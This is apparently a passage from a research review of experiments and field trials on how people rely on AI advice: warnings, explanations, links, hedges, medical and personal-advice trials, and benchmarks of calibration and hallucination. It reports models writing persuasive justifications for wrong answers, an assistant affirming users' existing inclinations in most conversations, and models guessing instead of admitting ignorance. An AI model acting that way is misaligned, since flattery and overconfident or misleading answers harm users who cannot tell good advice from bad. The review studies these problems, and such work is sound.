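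The highlighting made people more cautious about the LSAT advice in general. The share of unhelpful advice they followed fell by 18 points, and the share of helpful advice by 14 points, though the second drop was not significant. They also took longer and rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful. Villavicencio and colleagues found that coloured words instead increased agreement with medical answers, so the effect of this display is hard to predict.

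### Why explanations persuade and sources sometimes correct

An explanation gives the user something to evaluate, so it might be a better safeguard than a notice. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations with 308 people and eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, an AI called Theta gave a yes-or-no style answer, which was wrong half the time. The answer came alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links, or with both. Participants could open the links but not search the web.

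| Theta's answer came with | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Selective reliance | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67% | 78% | −11 points | 58 seconds |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | −5 points | 64 seconds |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 5 points | 79 seconds |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 3 points | 82 seconds |

Selective reliance starts below zero because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers often seemed more plausible.

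Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, and the two increases did not differ significantly. This happened because the explanations seemed about equally good either way. The researchers had asked ChatGPT to explain why each answer was correct, even when it was wrong. On a seven-point scale, participants rated how well Theta justified its answer at 5.52 when an explanation supported a right answer and 5.51 when it supported a wrong one. Users can't learn much about whether an answer is right from how good such explanations sound.

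Explanations also made people less curious. About 68 percent of participants wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask when they got no explanation or sources, but only about 28 percent did when they got an explanation.

Sources worked differently because they came from outside the answer. The links led to real pages that were mostly accurate even when Theta was wrong, so readers could see where the pages contradicted its answer. About 45 participants wrote that they went against Theta's answer when it conflicted with the sources. People spent about 11 seconds longer on a correct answer when it had links, but 30 seconds longer on a wrong one, probably because they were trying to resolve the conflict.

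Whether sources or explanations help more depends on how often the assistant is right. When it was wrong half the time, participants answered about 53 percent of the questions correctly with sources alone and 48 percent with explanations alone. Compared with sources, explanations raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the assistant was right and lowered it by 14.6 points when it was wrong. Explanations would therefore help more if the assistant were right more than 75 percent of the time (14.6/(14.6 + 4.8)), assuming people would react the same way to a better assistant. Speculative suggestions are more likely to fall below that level, where sources help more.

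Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. Theta's explanation about Brazil, for example, gave populations of 213 million for the country and about 430 million for the continent, which puts about half of the continent's people in Brazil. People agreed with the wrong answer 70 percent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83 percent of the time when it was consistent.

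The researchers did not add these contradictions on purpose, so the three questions may have differed from the others in other ways. None of the right explanations contradicted itself, so we don't know how a contradiction would affect people's response to good advice. As with the precise descriptions in the puzzle experiment, concrete details seem to have helped some people catch errors, but most still missed or ignored a visible contradiction.

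### Sources that few people open

In the same experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who had links but didn't open them. People who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. Nearly two thirds of the attempts to check a wrong answer still failed, so Blanchard and colleagues want researchers to record attempted and successful checks separately.

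Checking may be rarer still with commercial assistants. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that users hovered over or clicked on references less than 25 percent of the time on every system tested. ChatGPT users hovered over them about 22 percent of the time and clicked on them about 12 percent of the time. Users were still satisfied. In a pilot study for the experiment on everyday plans, only one of 21 people noticed an error that contradicted the plan's linked sources, while six noticed that a plan broke a stated requirement.

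Links can reassure people who never read them. In the Theta experiment, participants' confidence averaged 5.43 out of 7 when wrong answers had links and 4.92 when they did not. Several participants wrote that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible. Earlier experiments cited in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* also found that citations can raise trust even when the support is weak. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) points out that commercial assistants sometimes misrepresent or invent sources. Links to such sources would probably correct fewer errors than the links in the Theta experiment, which were unusually good.

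Putting the evidence inside the answer might help, since the same paper cites research in which people used sources more when they could expand them on the page. But *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a display that linked each claim in an AI's answer about research papers to its evidence, and found that the 26 participants trusted the AI less than with an ordinary display, while how much they relied on it didn't change significantly. Time pressure may have contributed, because several participants made few edits to the AI's text.

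A hedge could prompt people to open an answer's source. Sohn, Hong and Park (2025), in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, gave participants quiz answers with a source that either supported the answer or was clearly irrelevant. Participants opened the source for 70 percent of the answers that began "I'm not sure" and 30 percent of those that didn't. After opening it, they adopted 58 percent of answers with a supporting source and 16 percent of those with an irrelevant one.

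This would be the right response, but there were only six participants. The figures also imply that participants who didn't open the source adopted 62 percent of the answers with a relevant source and 99 percent of those with an irrelevant one. They couldn't see the difference, so the numbers can't be a reliable guide. The larger medical experiment with random hedges found only weaker signs of extra checking.

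Users can also ask the assistant to check its own answer. In a small preliminary study for the Theta experiment, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT, then revisited them using suggested follow-up prompts, such as one asking ChatGPT to explain why its answer might be wrong. They kept the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases. Across both rounds, participants answered correctly 11 times when ChatGPT was wrong, and in seven of those cases they had checked sources.

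### Making people think before they see the answer

Doctors and pilots use checklists and pauses to interrupt snap judgments. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the use of similar techniques with AI to this practice. Researchers call these techniques cognitive forcing functions because they make a person think before accepting advice.

In the best-known test, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) analysed data from 199 people who looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and picked a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them. It identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. Some participants saw the suggestion at once. Others had to decide first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

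When the AI identified the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion at once followed it 64 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for those in the three forcing designs. The forcing designs raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8 to 27 percent, still well short of the 49 percent who found it without any AI. On the full decision, including the replacement, the reduction in overreliance was small and not significant.

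Across all the questions, people chose the right ingredient 57 percent of the time with forcing and 56 percent without it. The AI was right on three quarters of the questions, and these averages imply that accuracy on those questions fell from about 72 to 67 percent with forcing. That loss nearly cancels out the gain of 19 points on the other quarter. Forcing would be worthwhile only where following a wrong suggestion does much more harm than missing a right one, as with sudden calf pain.

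Participants rated the forcing designs more complex than seeing the suggestion at once (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5), but did not find them significantly more demanding or like them significantly less. People tended to do worse when a system's AI was wrong if they said they would like to use that system often. A company that chose its design by user ratings might therefore choose one that offers little protection against wrong advice.

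The implicit answers in the experiment by Bo and colleagues apply the same idea to a language model. On the LSAT questions, people followed unhelpful advice 19 points less often and helpful advice 8 points less often, though the second drop was not significant. On the estimates, where people had to finish a calculation to learn the AI's number, following fell by 28 points for unhelpful advice and 24 for helpful advice. If following means moving more than halfway to the AI's number, they followed 45 percent of both kinds of advice. They also took nearly twice as long over the advice, relative to the time they had spent on their first answer. Many people seem to have decided that the advice wasn't worth the arithmetic, which protects them from bad advice without requiring them to judge its quality.

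Participants in a standard judge-advisor experiment also decide before they see any advice. Bo and colleagues point out that asking for a first answer can itself act as a forcing function. The weights of advice from such experiments may therefore understate how readily people follow an assistant when they ask it before forming their own view.

### Saying where the assistant tends to fail

A notice could warn only about the kinds of question that an assistant often gets wrong. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested this with fake hotel reviews, satellite images and photographs of birds. Participants worked alone, with a simulated AI, or with the AI and notes such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". There were 225 participants, 25 for each version of each task.

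The notes were far better targeted than hedges based on a language model's uncertainty. The AI misclassified eight of the 30 items each participant saw, and the notes covered seven of those errors but only three of the 22 right answers. But people with the notes were not significantly more accurate overall than people with the AI alone in any of the three tasks. They were more accurate than people without AI in two tasks, but this is a weaker test of the notes because the AI's other answers could explain the improvement.

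On items that carried notes, adding the note clearly improved on showing the AI's answer alone in one of six categories, which involved two similar kinds of woodpecker. People could tell the birds apart without AI, but did worse when they saw its answer without a warning. The note apparently let them return to their own judgment. In the review task, someone who read that the AI was right only 20 percent of the time could have been right 80 percent of the time by choosing the opposite answer. Participants didn't do this consistently enough to show a significant benefit.

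Blanchard and colleagues say the notes improved error-checking and reliance across all three tasks, which overstates the results. The groups were small, so useful effects may have gone undetected. The notes did not lead participants to rate the AI as less helpful or trustworthy. A similar note for an AI assistant might say that it often gets supplement doses wrong. The note would help most if the user could check the label or ask a pharmacist.

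### Questions before the answer

Some assistants ask the user a few questions before they make a recommendation. These questions resemble a prompt to think first, but in the experiment on everyday plans, they made people less careful. Half of the participants answered two questions about their preferences, such as whether they would rather install the lock themselves, before they saw each plan. The assistant then adapted its plan to their answers.

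People who had answered questions accepted 76 percent of the correct plans without changes, while those who hadn't accepted 61 percent. But the people who had answered questions also accepted more of the faulty plans, 52 percent compared with 39. Selective reliance, the difference between the acceptance rates for correct and faulty plans, was therefore similar in the two groups, at 24 and 22 points. Those who had answered questions spent 55 seconds reading each plan, compared with 81 seconds for the others, and were more satisfied with the assistant.

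Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the plans fitted people's preferences better, but that can't explain why they accepted more plans that broke a requirement. People who had answered questions accepted 60 percent of the faulty plans when the mistake was in a part that a question had covered, and 43 percent when it was elsewhere. For example, an assistant might ask whether someone wants to install a lock themselves and respect that choice, but propose delivery in two weeks when the user needs it in one. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people who feel understood see less need to check.

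The questions in this experiment were only about preferences. An assistant that asked the person with cramps about kidney disease could avoid a dangerous suggestion, which may be worth some loss of vigilance. Participants also only said whether they would use a plan and did not have to carry it out.

### How the choices compare

No experiment has tested all of these choices on the same answers, so effect sizes in different rows of the table can't be compared directly. Changes are in percentage points, relative to similar advice without the addition unless otherwise noted.

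| Choice | Wrong or unhelpful advice followed | Right or helpful advice followed | Cost to the user | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General notice | No detectable effect in Kıyak and colleagues or Spearing and colleagues; down 12 on LSAT questions in Bo and colleagues | Up 5 on LSAT questions, not significant | Little time; advice seems less helpful | Moderate that the effect is small; one fragile positive result |
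| Banner naming a fault | No detectable effect on judgments in Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues | Untested | Less trust and interest in returning | Good for flattery; one large trial |
| Fact-check of the specific text | Less influence in Spearing and colleagues | Untested | Some reading; someone must know the error | Moderate; one experiment |
| Explanation | Up 5 in Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues | Up 11 | About 6 seconds; fewer follow-up questions | Good that it raises both; agrees with earlier research |
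| Links to sources | Down 10 in Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues | Up 6 | About 20 seconds; more confidence even in wrong answers | Moderate; the sources were unusually accurate |
| Visible contradictions | Down 14 compared with consistent explanations | Untested | No detectable extra time | Weak; only three questions |
| Hedge with a source | More checking in Sohn and colleagues; effect on wrong answers unclear | Unclear | Time to open the source | Very weak; six people |
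| Highlighted words | Down 18 on LSAT questions and 8 on estimates in Bo and colleagues | Down 14 and up 2 | More time; advice seems less accurate and helpful | Weak; another experiment found more agreement |
| Answer left implicit | Down 19 on LSAT questions and 28 on estimates in Bo and colleagues | Down 8 and 24 | Up to twice the relative time; advice seems less helpful | Moderate that it causes caution; weak that it improves selection |
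| Deciding first, clicking or waiting | Down 16 when choosing the ingredient in Buçinca and colleagues | Accuracy down about 5, estimated from averages | System seems more complex | Moderate, but with a simulated AI before ChatGPT |
| Notes on where the AI fails | Clear gain in one of six categories in Cabrera and colleagues | No significant change | No detectable loss of trust or helpfulness | Weak; small groups, no language model |
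| Questions about preferences | Up 13 in Zheng and colleagues | Up 15 | 26 seconds less reading; more satisfaction | Moderate; one experiment with hypothetical choices |

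## Trials with longer conversations and decisions in daily life

In most of the experiments so far, people spent a few minutes on questions that researchers had chosen. The person with cramps chose their own question, may talk to the assistant for longer, and has to live with the result. A few trials come closer to this situation, because people discussed their own problems or made real decisions about medical care, work or money.

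### Twenty minutes of personal advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports one of these trials, which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, ran in July 2025. The 2,302 participants were broadly representative of UK adults. Each chose health, careers or relationships and answered some questions about it. Most then spent 20 minutes discussing a problem in that area with GPT-4o. A control group, about one in nine, talked to it about a hobby or interest instead. Two to three weeks later, about 95 percent of participants returned and reported whether they had followed the advice.

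Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6 percent said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5 percent of the control group. These figures are high for a single conversation, but they are self-reported. Someone advised to go to bed earlier might have done so twice in three weeks and truthfully answered yes. Others may have misremembered or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

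The control group also complicates the comparison. Nobody had told GPT-4o to give these people advice, but it made suggestions about their hobbies anyway, and 59.5 percent said they had followed them, perhaps because trying a new board game is easy or because many people tend to answer yes. The control group therefore doesn't show what people with a personal problem would have done without advice, and some would have gone to bed earlier anyway. The 16-point gap is between two kinds of conversation, one of which included more suggestions from the assistant.

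Most of the advice was also safe to follow. A second AI model checked every reply before the participant saw it, and GPT-4o had to replace any that the model classed as potentially harmful. The researchers later reviewed the blocked replies and judged that 0.09 percent of everything GPT-4o wrote may have been harmful. Without the filter, 22 participants would have seen at least one such reply. The trial therefore can't show how often people follow harmful advice, and a high rate of following isn't evidence of overreliance. However, the filter didn't check how strong the evidence for the advice was, so it would have passed a harmless remedy that probably doesn't work.

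Following the advice had no clear benefit either. Just after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed a hobby, but by the follow-up the two groups no longer differed. People who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. Those who followed it may have been more motivated to make changes.

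### What the general caution did and didn't do

The researchers told all participants that the advice came from a language model and to treat it with caution. About three quarters still reported following it, so a general warning doesn't stop most people from acting. Because everyone received the warning, we can't tell whether it stopped anyone. Tests that compared people who saw a notice with people who didn't are better evidence, and most found little effect.

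The filter had removed the worst advice, so a cautious person could also have followed most of the rest after thinking it over. A caution works if it makes people reject bad suggestions more often, but this trial contained too few bad suggestions to test that.

The trial provides even less evidence about hedges. The researchers used an AI grader to count the advice in each conversation, and its instructions gave "You might want to try meditation" and "I recommend that you start with small steps" as equally good examples of advice, so tentative and firm suggestions counted the same. Someone could compare tentative and firm advice in the transcripts, but an assistant probably hedges more on some problems than on others, and people may follow advice on those problems more or less often for reasons unrelated to hedging. A proper test would have the assistant hedge for some people and not for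 others, as the single-answer experiments did.

The researchers did vary how careful the assistant was. For half of the people with a personal problem, they told it to give only evidence-based advice, check whether anything made the advice unsuitable for the user, and refer the user to an expert where necessary. These instructions slightly reduced the amount of advice it gave but made no detectable difference to how many people followed the advice. The researchers didn't tell the assistant to use uncertain wording, so this isn't a test of hedging either.

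### Severity, stakes and personal information

Under the threshold rule, people should need more certainty before acting when a mistake would do more harm. Participants in the trial showed little sign of this. They followed advice most often when their problems were of intermediate severity, but 62 percent of those with the most severe problems still reported following it. An AI grader rated the stakes of the main suggestion in each conversation, based on how much difference it would make, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take. People reported following even high-stakes suggestions more than 60 percent of the time.

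Luettgau and colleagues conclude that users don't adjust their reliance to the possible consequences, but the data may support only a weaker claim. The estimated trend in reliance was slightly downward as the stakes rose, and its margin of error only just included no change. Very few suggestions had very high stakes. The stakes score also combined possible benefits and losses, while the threshold rule depends on the ratio between them. Changing careers, for example, can bring a large benefit as well as a large loss. Following high-stakes advice can also be sensible, for example if the assistant told someone with a serious illness to see a doctor.

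Still, most people with serious problems in this trial did what the assistant suggested, or at least said they did. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes that users will protect themselves by being more skeptical when more depends on the advice, such as when an AI reassures someone with sudden calf pain.

Half of the people with a personal problem talked to an assistant that had information about them, including their age, questionnaire answers and details of the problem. This raised the share who said they followed the advice from 73.6 to 77.7 percent, though the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 8 points. The advice may have suited these people better, which would be a good reason to follow it. They may also have trusted the assistant because it seemed to know them, as people did when an assistant asked about their preferences before planning a purchase.

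Personalisation doesn't always make advice more persuasive. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with an AI on five consecutive days. One group's assistant was given their answers to a long survey, another's had access to their earlier conversations, and a third's had no information about them. After the first conversation, people in the two personalised groups reported being less inclined to take the advice than those in the third group. The assistant with a memory had no earlier conversations to use that day, so its instructions to personalise may have been enough to put people off.

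Over the five days, people in all three groups became more willing to take the assistant's advice and rated it as more competent. The researchers then tested overreliance with a separate task in which an AI suggested unusual uses for a household object, some of them impossible. People in the personalised groups did not accept more of the impossible suggestions than the others did. The increase in trust over repeated use may matter more than personalisation, since few people can learn within five days whether advice about a friendship was good. A hedge that works in the first conversation could lose some of its effect as the user comes to trust the assistant.

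### How people lost good medical suggestions

People can do badly by following a bad suggestion, by failing to get a good one, or by getting a good one and not using it. An Oxford trial shows the last two problems. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked them to imagine having the symptoms at home. They had to choose a level of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each of the ten cases and listed the relevant conditions.

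The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all models from 2024, or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. The researchers also gave the full descriptions directly to the models.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
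|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 95% | 56% |
| Models in conversation with users | About 69% | Not measured |
| Users after the conversation | At most 34.5% in any group | At most 44.2% in any group |
| Control group | Better than users of a model, with odds 1.76 times as high | No significant difference from users of a model |

The fall from 95 to 69 percent happened because the models often lacked necessary information or misinterpreted what they were given. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out important details, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two people sent very similar messages describing a bleed around the brain, and one received advice to seek emergency care while the other received advice to lie down in a dark room.

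The larger fall, from 69 to 34.5 percent, came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. In at least about half of these conversations, the user's final answer included no relevant condition. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34 percent were relevant. Of the conditions users listed in their answers, including any they added themselves, 39 percent were relevant. Users therefore chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random.

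*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a mix of good and bad information that users struggled to tell apart. Targeted hedges might help by making some conditions in the list look more likely than others. One participant explained their choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident", which suggests some people were already looking for such cues. But hedges can't supply a condition that the model failed to suggest because the user left out a symptom.

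Participants weren't ill, so they had less reason to worry or to give a full account. The models tested are also old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. When another AI model played the patient, it named a relevant condition 61 percent of the time, far more often than real people using the same assistants. Tests with simulated patients can therefore make an assistant look safer than it is.

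People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. Using a model didn't clearly correct this, although GPT-4o users leaned slightly towards more urgent care. For someone with calf pain, talking to a 2024 model would probably have made little difference to whether they saw a doctor in time.

### Cautious advice before a hospital visit

Records of medical care avoid the problem of self-reported behaviour. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment covering 11,666 outpatient visits at a large public hospital in China. For half of the visits, patients received a link to a medical chatbot when they booked, on average a day before seeing the doctor. They used the chatbot before 17 percent of these visits.

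Users constantly saw a reminder on the screen that the chatbot didn't replace professional advice. Its answers, however, were far more cautious about antibiotics than about diagnostic tests. When it mentioned antibiotics, it added a caution 88 percent of the time, such as a warning about side effects, but when it mentioned tests, it recommended them without any caution 95 percent of the time. It also raised these subjects itself. Patients mentioned tests in 8.5 percent of their messages, while the chatbot mentioned them in 58 percent of its replies.

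Care at the hospital changed in line with the chatbot's advice. Access to the chatbot lowered the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points from 87 percent, and raised the share that included a test by 2.7 points from 23 percent. If access affected only the patients who used the chatbot, using it lowered prescriptions by about 27 points (4.6/0.17) and raised testing by about 16 (2.7/0.17). The changes occurred mainly with doctors who said they were open to patients' views, so patients probably passed the advice on by asking for tests or questioning medicines.

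The on-screen reminder was the same for medicines and tests, so it can't explain why one fell and the other rose. The content of the advice must have made the difference. This is the best evidence that caution attached to a particular suggestion can affect real decisions. But a warning about side effects means that the harm H may be large, whereas a hedge such as "I'm not sure this works" means that the probability p is low. The researchers also didn't vary the cautions, so the chatbot may have discouraged medicines in other ways.

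It is also unclear whether patients benefited. Doctors in China often prescribe too many medicines, but some of the prescriptions they didn't write may have been useful, and some of the extra tests may have been unnecessary. An assistant that hedges on everything except advice to get tested may replace harm from unneeded drugs with harm from unneeded tests. In a survey that only 13 percent of patients answered, those with access to the chatbot also said they were less willing to follow their doctor's advice.

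### Earnings estimates over a week of work

Drivers who deliver food or carry passengers for apps such as Uber can't know in advance what they will earn in a given hour. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) gave 51 of them a tool that recommended when to work and estimated their earnings from past data. Thirty-three used it for all seven days. Unlike participants in a short experiment, they could compare the estimates with their own pay every day.

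Each driver saw one of four displays. The basic one showed average earnings for the week and for each hour, and the second replaced the weekly average with daily ones. The third added a range, from earnings in a bad hour or week to earnings in a good one. The fourth had the same range but more guarded wording, describing what "a driver following this schedule will earn" on average instead of estimating what "you will earn".

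| Display | Trust before use (1 to 5) | Daily trust compared with the basic display | Continued reliance compared with the basic display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic averages | 3.3 | | |
| Daily averages | 3.6 | −0.1 | +27 points |
| Range | 4.2 | +0.4 | +18 points |
| Range with guarded wording | 3.4 | −0.4 | +27 points |

Before they used the tool, drivers trusted the range more than the basic averages, but the guarded wording removed this advantage. Drivers who saw the guarded wording were still significantly more likely than those with the basic display to keep relying on the tool from one day to the next, perhaps because they expected less of it and so had less reason to feel let down.

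This result would be important if it held up, but the groups were tiny and the researchers made many comparisons. Their measure of reliance also counted drivers as relying less if they didn't fill in the next day's survey, so it partly measures who stayed in the study. It doesn't show whether anyone drove at the recommended times.

Drivers' experience affected their reliance on the tool more clearly than the display did. Those who felt they had earned at least as much as the tool estimated were about 21 percentage points more likely to keep relying on it. Interviews with seven drivers suggest how people read a range. Three of the four who had seen one said they paid attention to its optimistic end. One lost trust because the pessimistic end seemed too low to be true. This fits the earlier finding that the word "possible" makes people think of the best outcomes, so even a wide range that accurately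 reflects the uncertainty can leave someone with high hopes.

### Convincing advice that changed no donations

Advice that people find convincing may not change what they do. In an experiment in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how much of a £97 lottery prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. The researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision with real money. Some participants first discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person, and some decided without a discussion.

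People found the AI's advice much more convincing than human advice and trusted the AI more. But average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. These differences could easily be due to chance.

The weight-of-advice formula suggests why an effect would have been hard to see. The amounts the AI recommended averaged £36.70. Someone who would otherwise give £30.40 and moved 30 percent of the way towards that average would give about £1.90 more. Since the AI named an amount in only 64 percent of conversations, the average donation would rise by about £1.20, well within each group's margin of error of about £4. The result therefore doesn't show that people ignored the advice.

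The AI also affirmed what the person was already inclined to do in 87 percent of conversations, compared with 47 percent for human advisors. When the researchers asked the same model directly, without a user's opinion, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. An assistant that goes along with its users may change few decisions but still strengthen bad ones. If someone already thinks their calf pain is just a cramp, the assistant's agreement could be enough to keep them at home.

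Money decisions may be hard to change in general. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 400 people chose how to invest a pension. Those whose initial choices were further from the AI's recommendation mostly made final choices that were further from it too. Giving reasons for the recommendation made no detectable difference to how closely people followed it.

### How well the short experiments predicted these results

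These trials confirmed two findings from the short experiments, that a general warning leaves most of an assistant's influence in place and that people have trouble picking out its mistakes. Users in the Oxford trial did barely better than chance at choosing among the conditions a model suggested, much like the people in the puzzle experiment who judged moves from the AI's default messages. The drivers' early trust in ranges is also consistent with the sports studies, in which a range made advice slightly more persuasive.

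The advice-taking experiments were less successful at predicting how much a good assistant helps. In the medical experiment with random hedges, plain answers would have improved accuracy if the AI had been right more than about 75 percent of the time. The models in the Oxford trial named a relevant condition 95 percent of the time when they worked alone, yet their users did worse than people with a search engine. In the medical experiment, the researchers had written the questions, so no information could be lost between the user and the AI. In a real conversation, the figure to compare with 75 percent is the accuracy of what the assistant tells the user. In the Oxford trial, only 34 percent of the suggested conditions were relevant.

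The size of the influence is harder to compare because it was measured in different ways. Judges typically give advice a weight of 0.2 to 0.4, while three quarters of the people in the AI Security Institute's trial said they had followed the advice. Someone who moves a third of the way towards a suggestion might well say they followed it. The people in that trial had also come to discuss a problem of their own, and the event-planning studies suggested that people rely more on advice they have asked for.

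None of these trials varied how hedged the advice about people's own problems was and then checked what people did. Such a trial would be feasible for cheap and fairly safe suggestions. Researchers could have people with night cramps talk to an assistant that tells half of them magnesium "might help, but the evidence is weak" and the other half that it "helps", then ask for pharmacy receipts a month later. Comparing the hedged group with a third group that was never told about magnesium would show how many people bought it because of the hedged suggestion.

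## Usage records, surveys and reported cases

People who use an assistant in daily life see only one wording of its answer. Whether hedges protect them depends on how often assistants hedge weak suggestions and on what people do after reading a hedge. Researchers can measure the first by testing the models. They know much less about what people do, because chat logs, surveys and reported cases each capture only part of it.

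### How well models place their own hedges

In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) measured how well the wording of models' answers separates right answers from wrong ones. They collected people's ratings of how confident thousands of sentences sounded, and used ratings like these to train a small program that gives any sentence a confidence score. Then they asked a range of models short factual questions. The table gives the AUC for four of the models, where 0.5 is again no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

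| Model | Given only the question | Told to hedge when unsure | Asked for a score from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

When GPT-5 received only the question, its wording did not help predict its errors, but its numerical scores did. The reverse was true of Claude Sonnet 4, so neither words nor numbers are always the better format.

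The person with cramps is unlikely to add "hedge if you're unsure" to their question, but a company can put that instruction at the start of every conversation. It can also train a model to hedge without being told. Tao and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on hedged answers that matched its uncertainty. Its AUC rose from 0.48 to 0.58 on the same test and from 0.50 to 0.73 on another set of questions.

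These scores count a refusal as zero confidence, so a model can score well by declining questions it can't answer, even if it rarely hedges. Each question also had only one correct answer, and the models date from 2025. The test left out a problem that arises with advice about cramps. A model could accurately recall that health websites recommend magnesium, and so have no reason to hedge, even though the websites rely on weak evidence.

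### When the words don't match the odds

A hedge in the right place can still mislead if the model uses words differently from its readers. Duan and colleagues compiled the probabilities that people attach to 115 phrases, then calculated which values would best predict whether GPT-4o's answers to science questions were right. People read "very likely" as about 85 percent, but the best-fitting value for GPT-4o was 36 percent. The fitted values for "I think" and "almost certain" were 71 and 68 percent, while people read them as 63 and 92 percent.

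The fitted values are not accuracy rates, since the fitting procedure gave "likely" a value of 0, which can't be a realistic chance of being right. The researchers had also prompted the model to use such phrases. The mismatch still matters because readers agree much better on the order of probability words than on their exact meaning. If a model's phrases don't follow that order, a reader who tries the "likely" remedy before the "possible" one may be choosing badly. On a set of school mathematics problems, interpreting GPT-4o's phrases the way people do was worse than guessing, with an AUC of 0.41.

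A model may also describe good numbers poorly. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, simulated forecasts of events such as floods, cancer and allergic reactions to drugs. Each forecast was a set of 100 probabilities. The model had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the forecast was.

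The models usually produced the same phrase when they were given the same forecast again. But their phrases didn't reliably follow the order of the numbers, and they were much worse at describing the certainty of a forecast than the likelihood of an event. Giving them the summary figures, so that no calculation was needed, didn't solve the problem.

People can easily confuse how likely a remedy is to work with how certain that estimate is. Large trials might show that one remedy helps 60 percent of people, while for another, 60 percent is a guess based on a few patients. Someone might buy the first and look for more evidence on the second, but only if the assistant's wording distinguishes the two estimates. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite research in which models were less likely to explain a probability when the situation was severe or the user sounded anxious. Someone frightened by sudden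 calf pain could therefore get less information about the odds than someone asking calmly about night cramps.

### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, launched a benchmark called AA-Omniscience to measure how often models guess when the best answer is "I don't know". The company was concerned that rewarding right answers without penalizing wrong ones gives developers a reason to make their models attempt every question. The benchmark's original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics.

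The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model failed to answer correctly, which also include partial answers and refusals. In autumn 2026, the rate was 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives rates of 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

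Training can change this habit quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company later removed questions that had become too easy, so the 51 and 59 percent figures don't show that the newer Astra guesses more than the older one.

The hallucination rate leaves out the questions a model got right, so a rate of 59 percent also doesn't mean that 59 percent of answers are wrong. The published scores are enough to estimate the share of wrong answers for two models. The benchmark's net score appears to be the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. If so, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which got 68 percent right and had a net score of 46, got about 22 percent wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11 percent, which implies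 that it got about 59 percent right and 5 percent wrong.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial answer or refusal | Share right when it gave a full answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 93% |

Fable 5.1 gave more correct answers overall, but about a quarter of its full answers were wrong. Carbon declined to answer far more often, and only about 7 percent of its full answers were wrong. Someone who used both would have good reason to trust a full answer from Carbon more.

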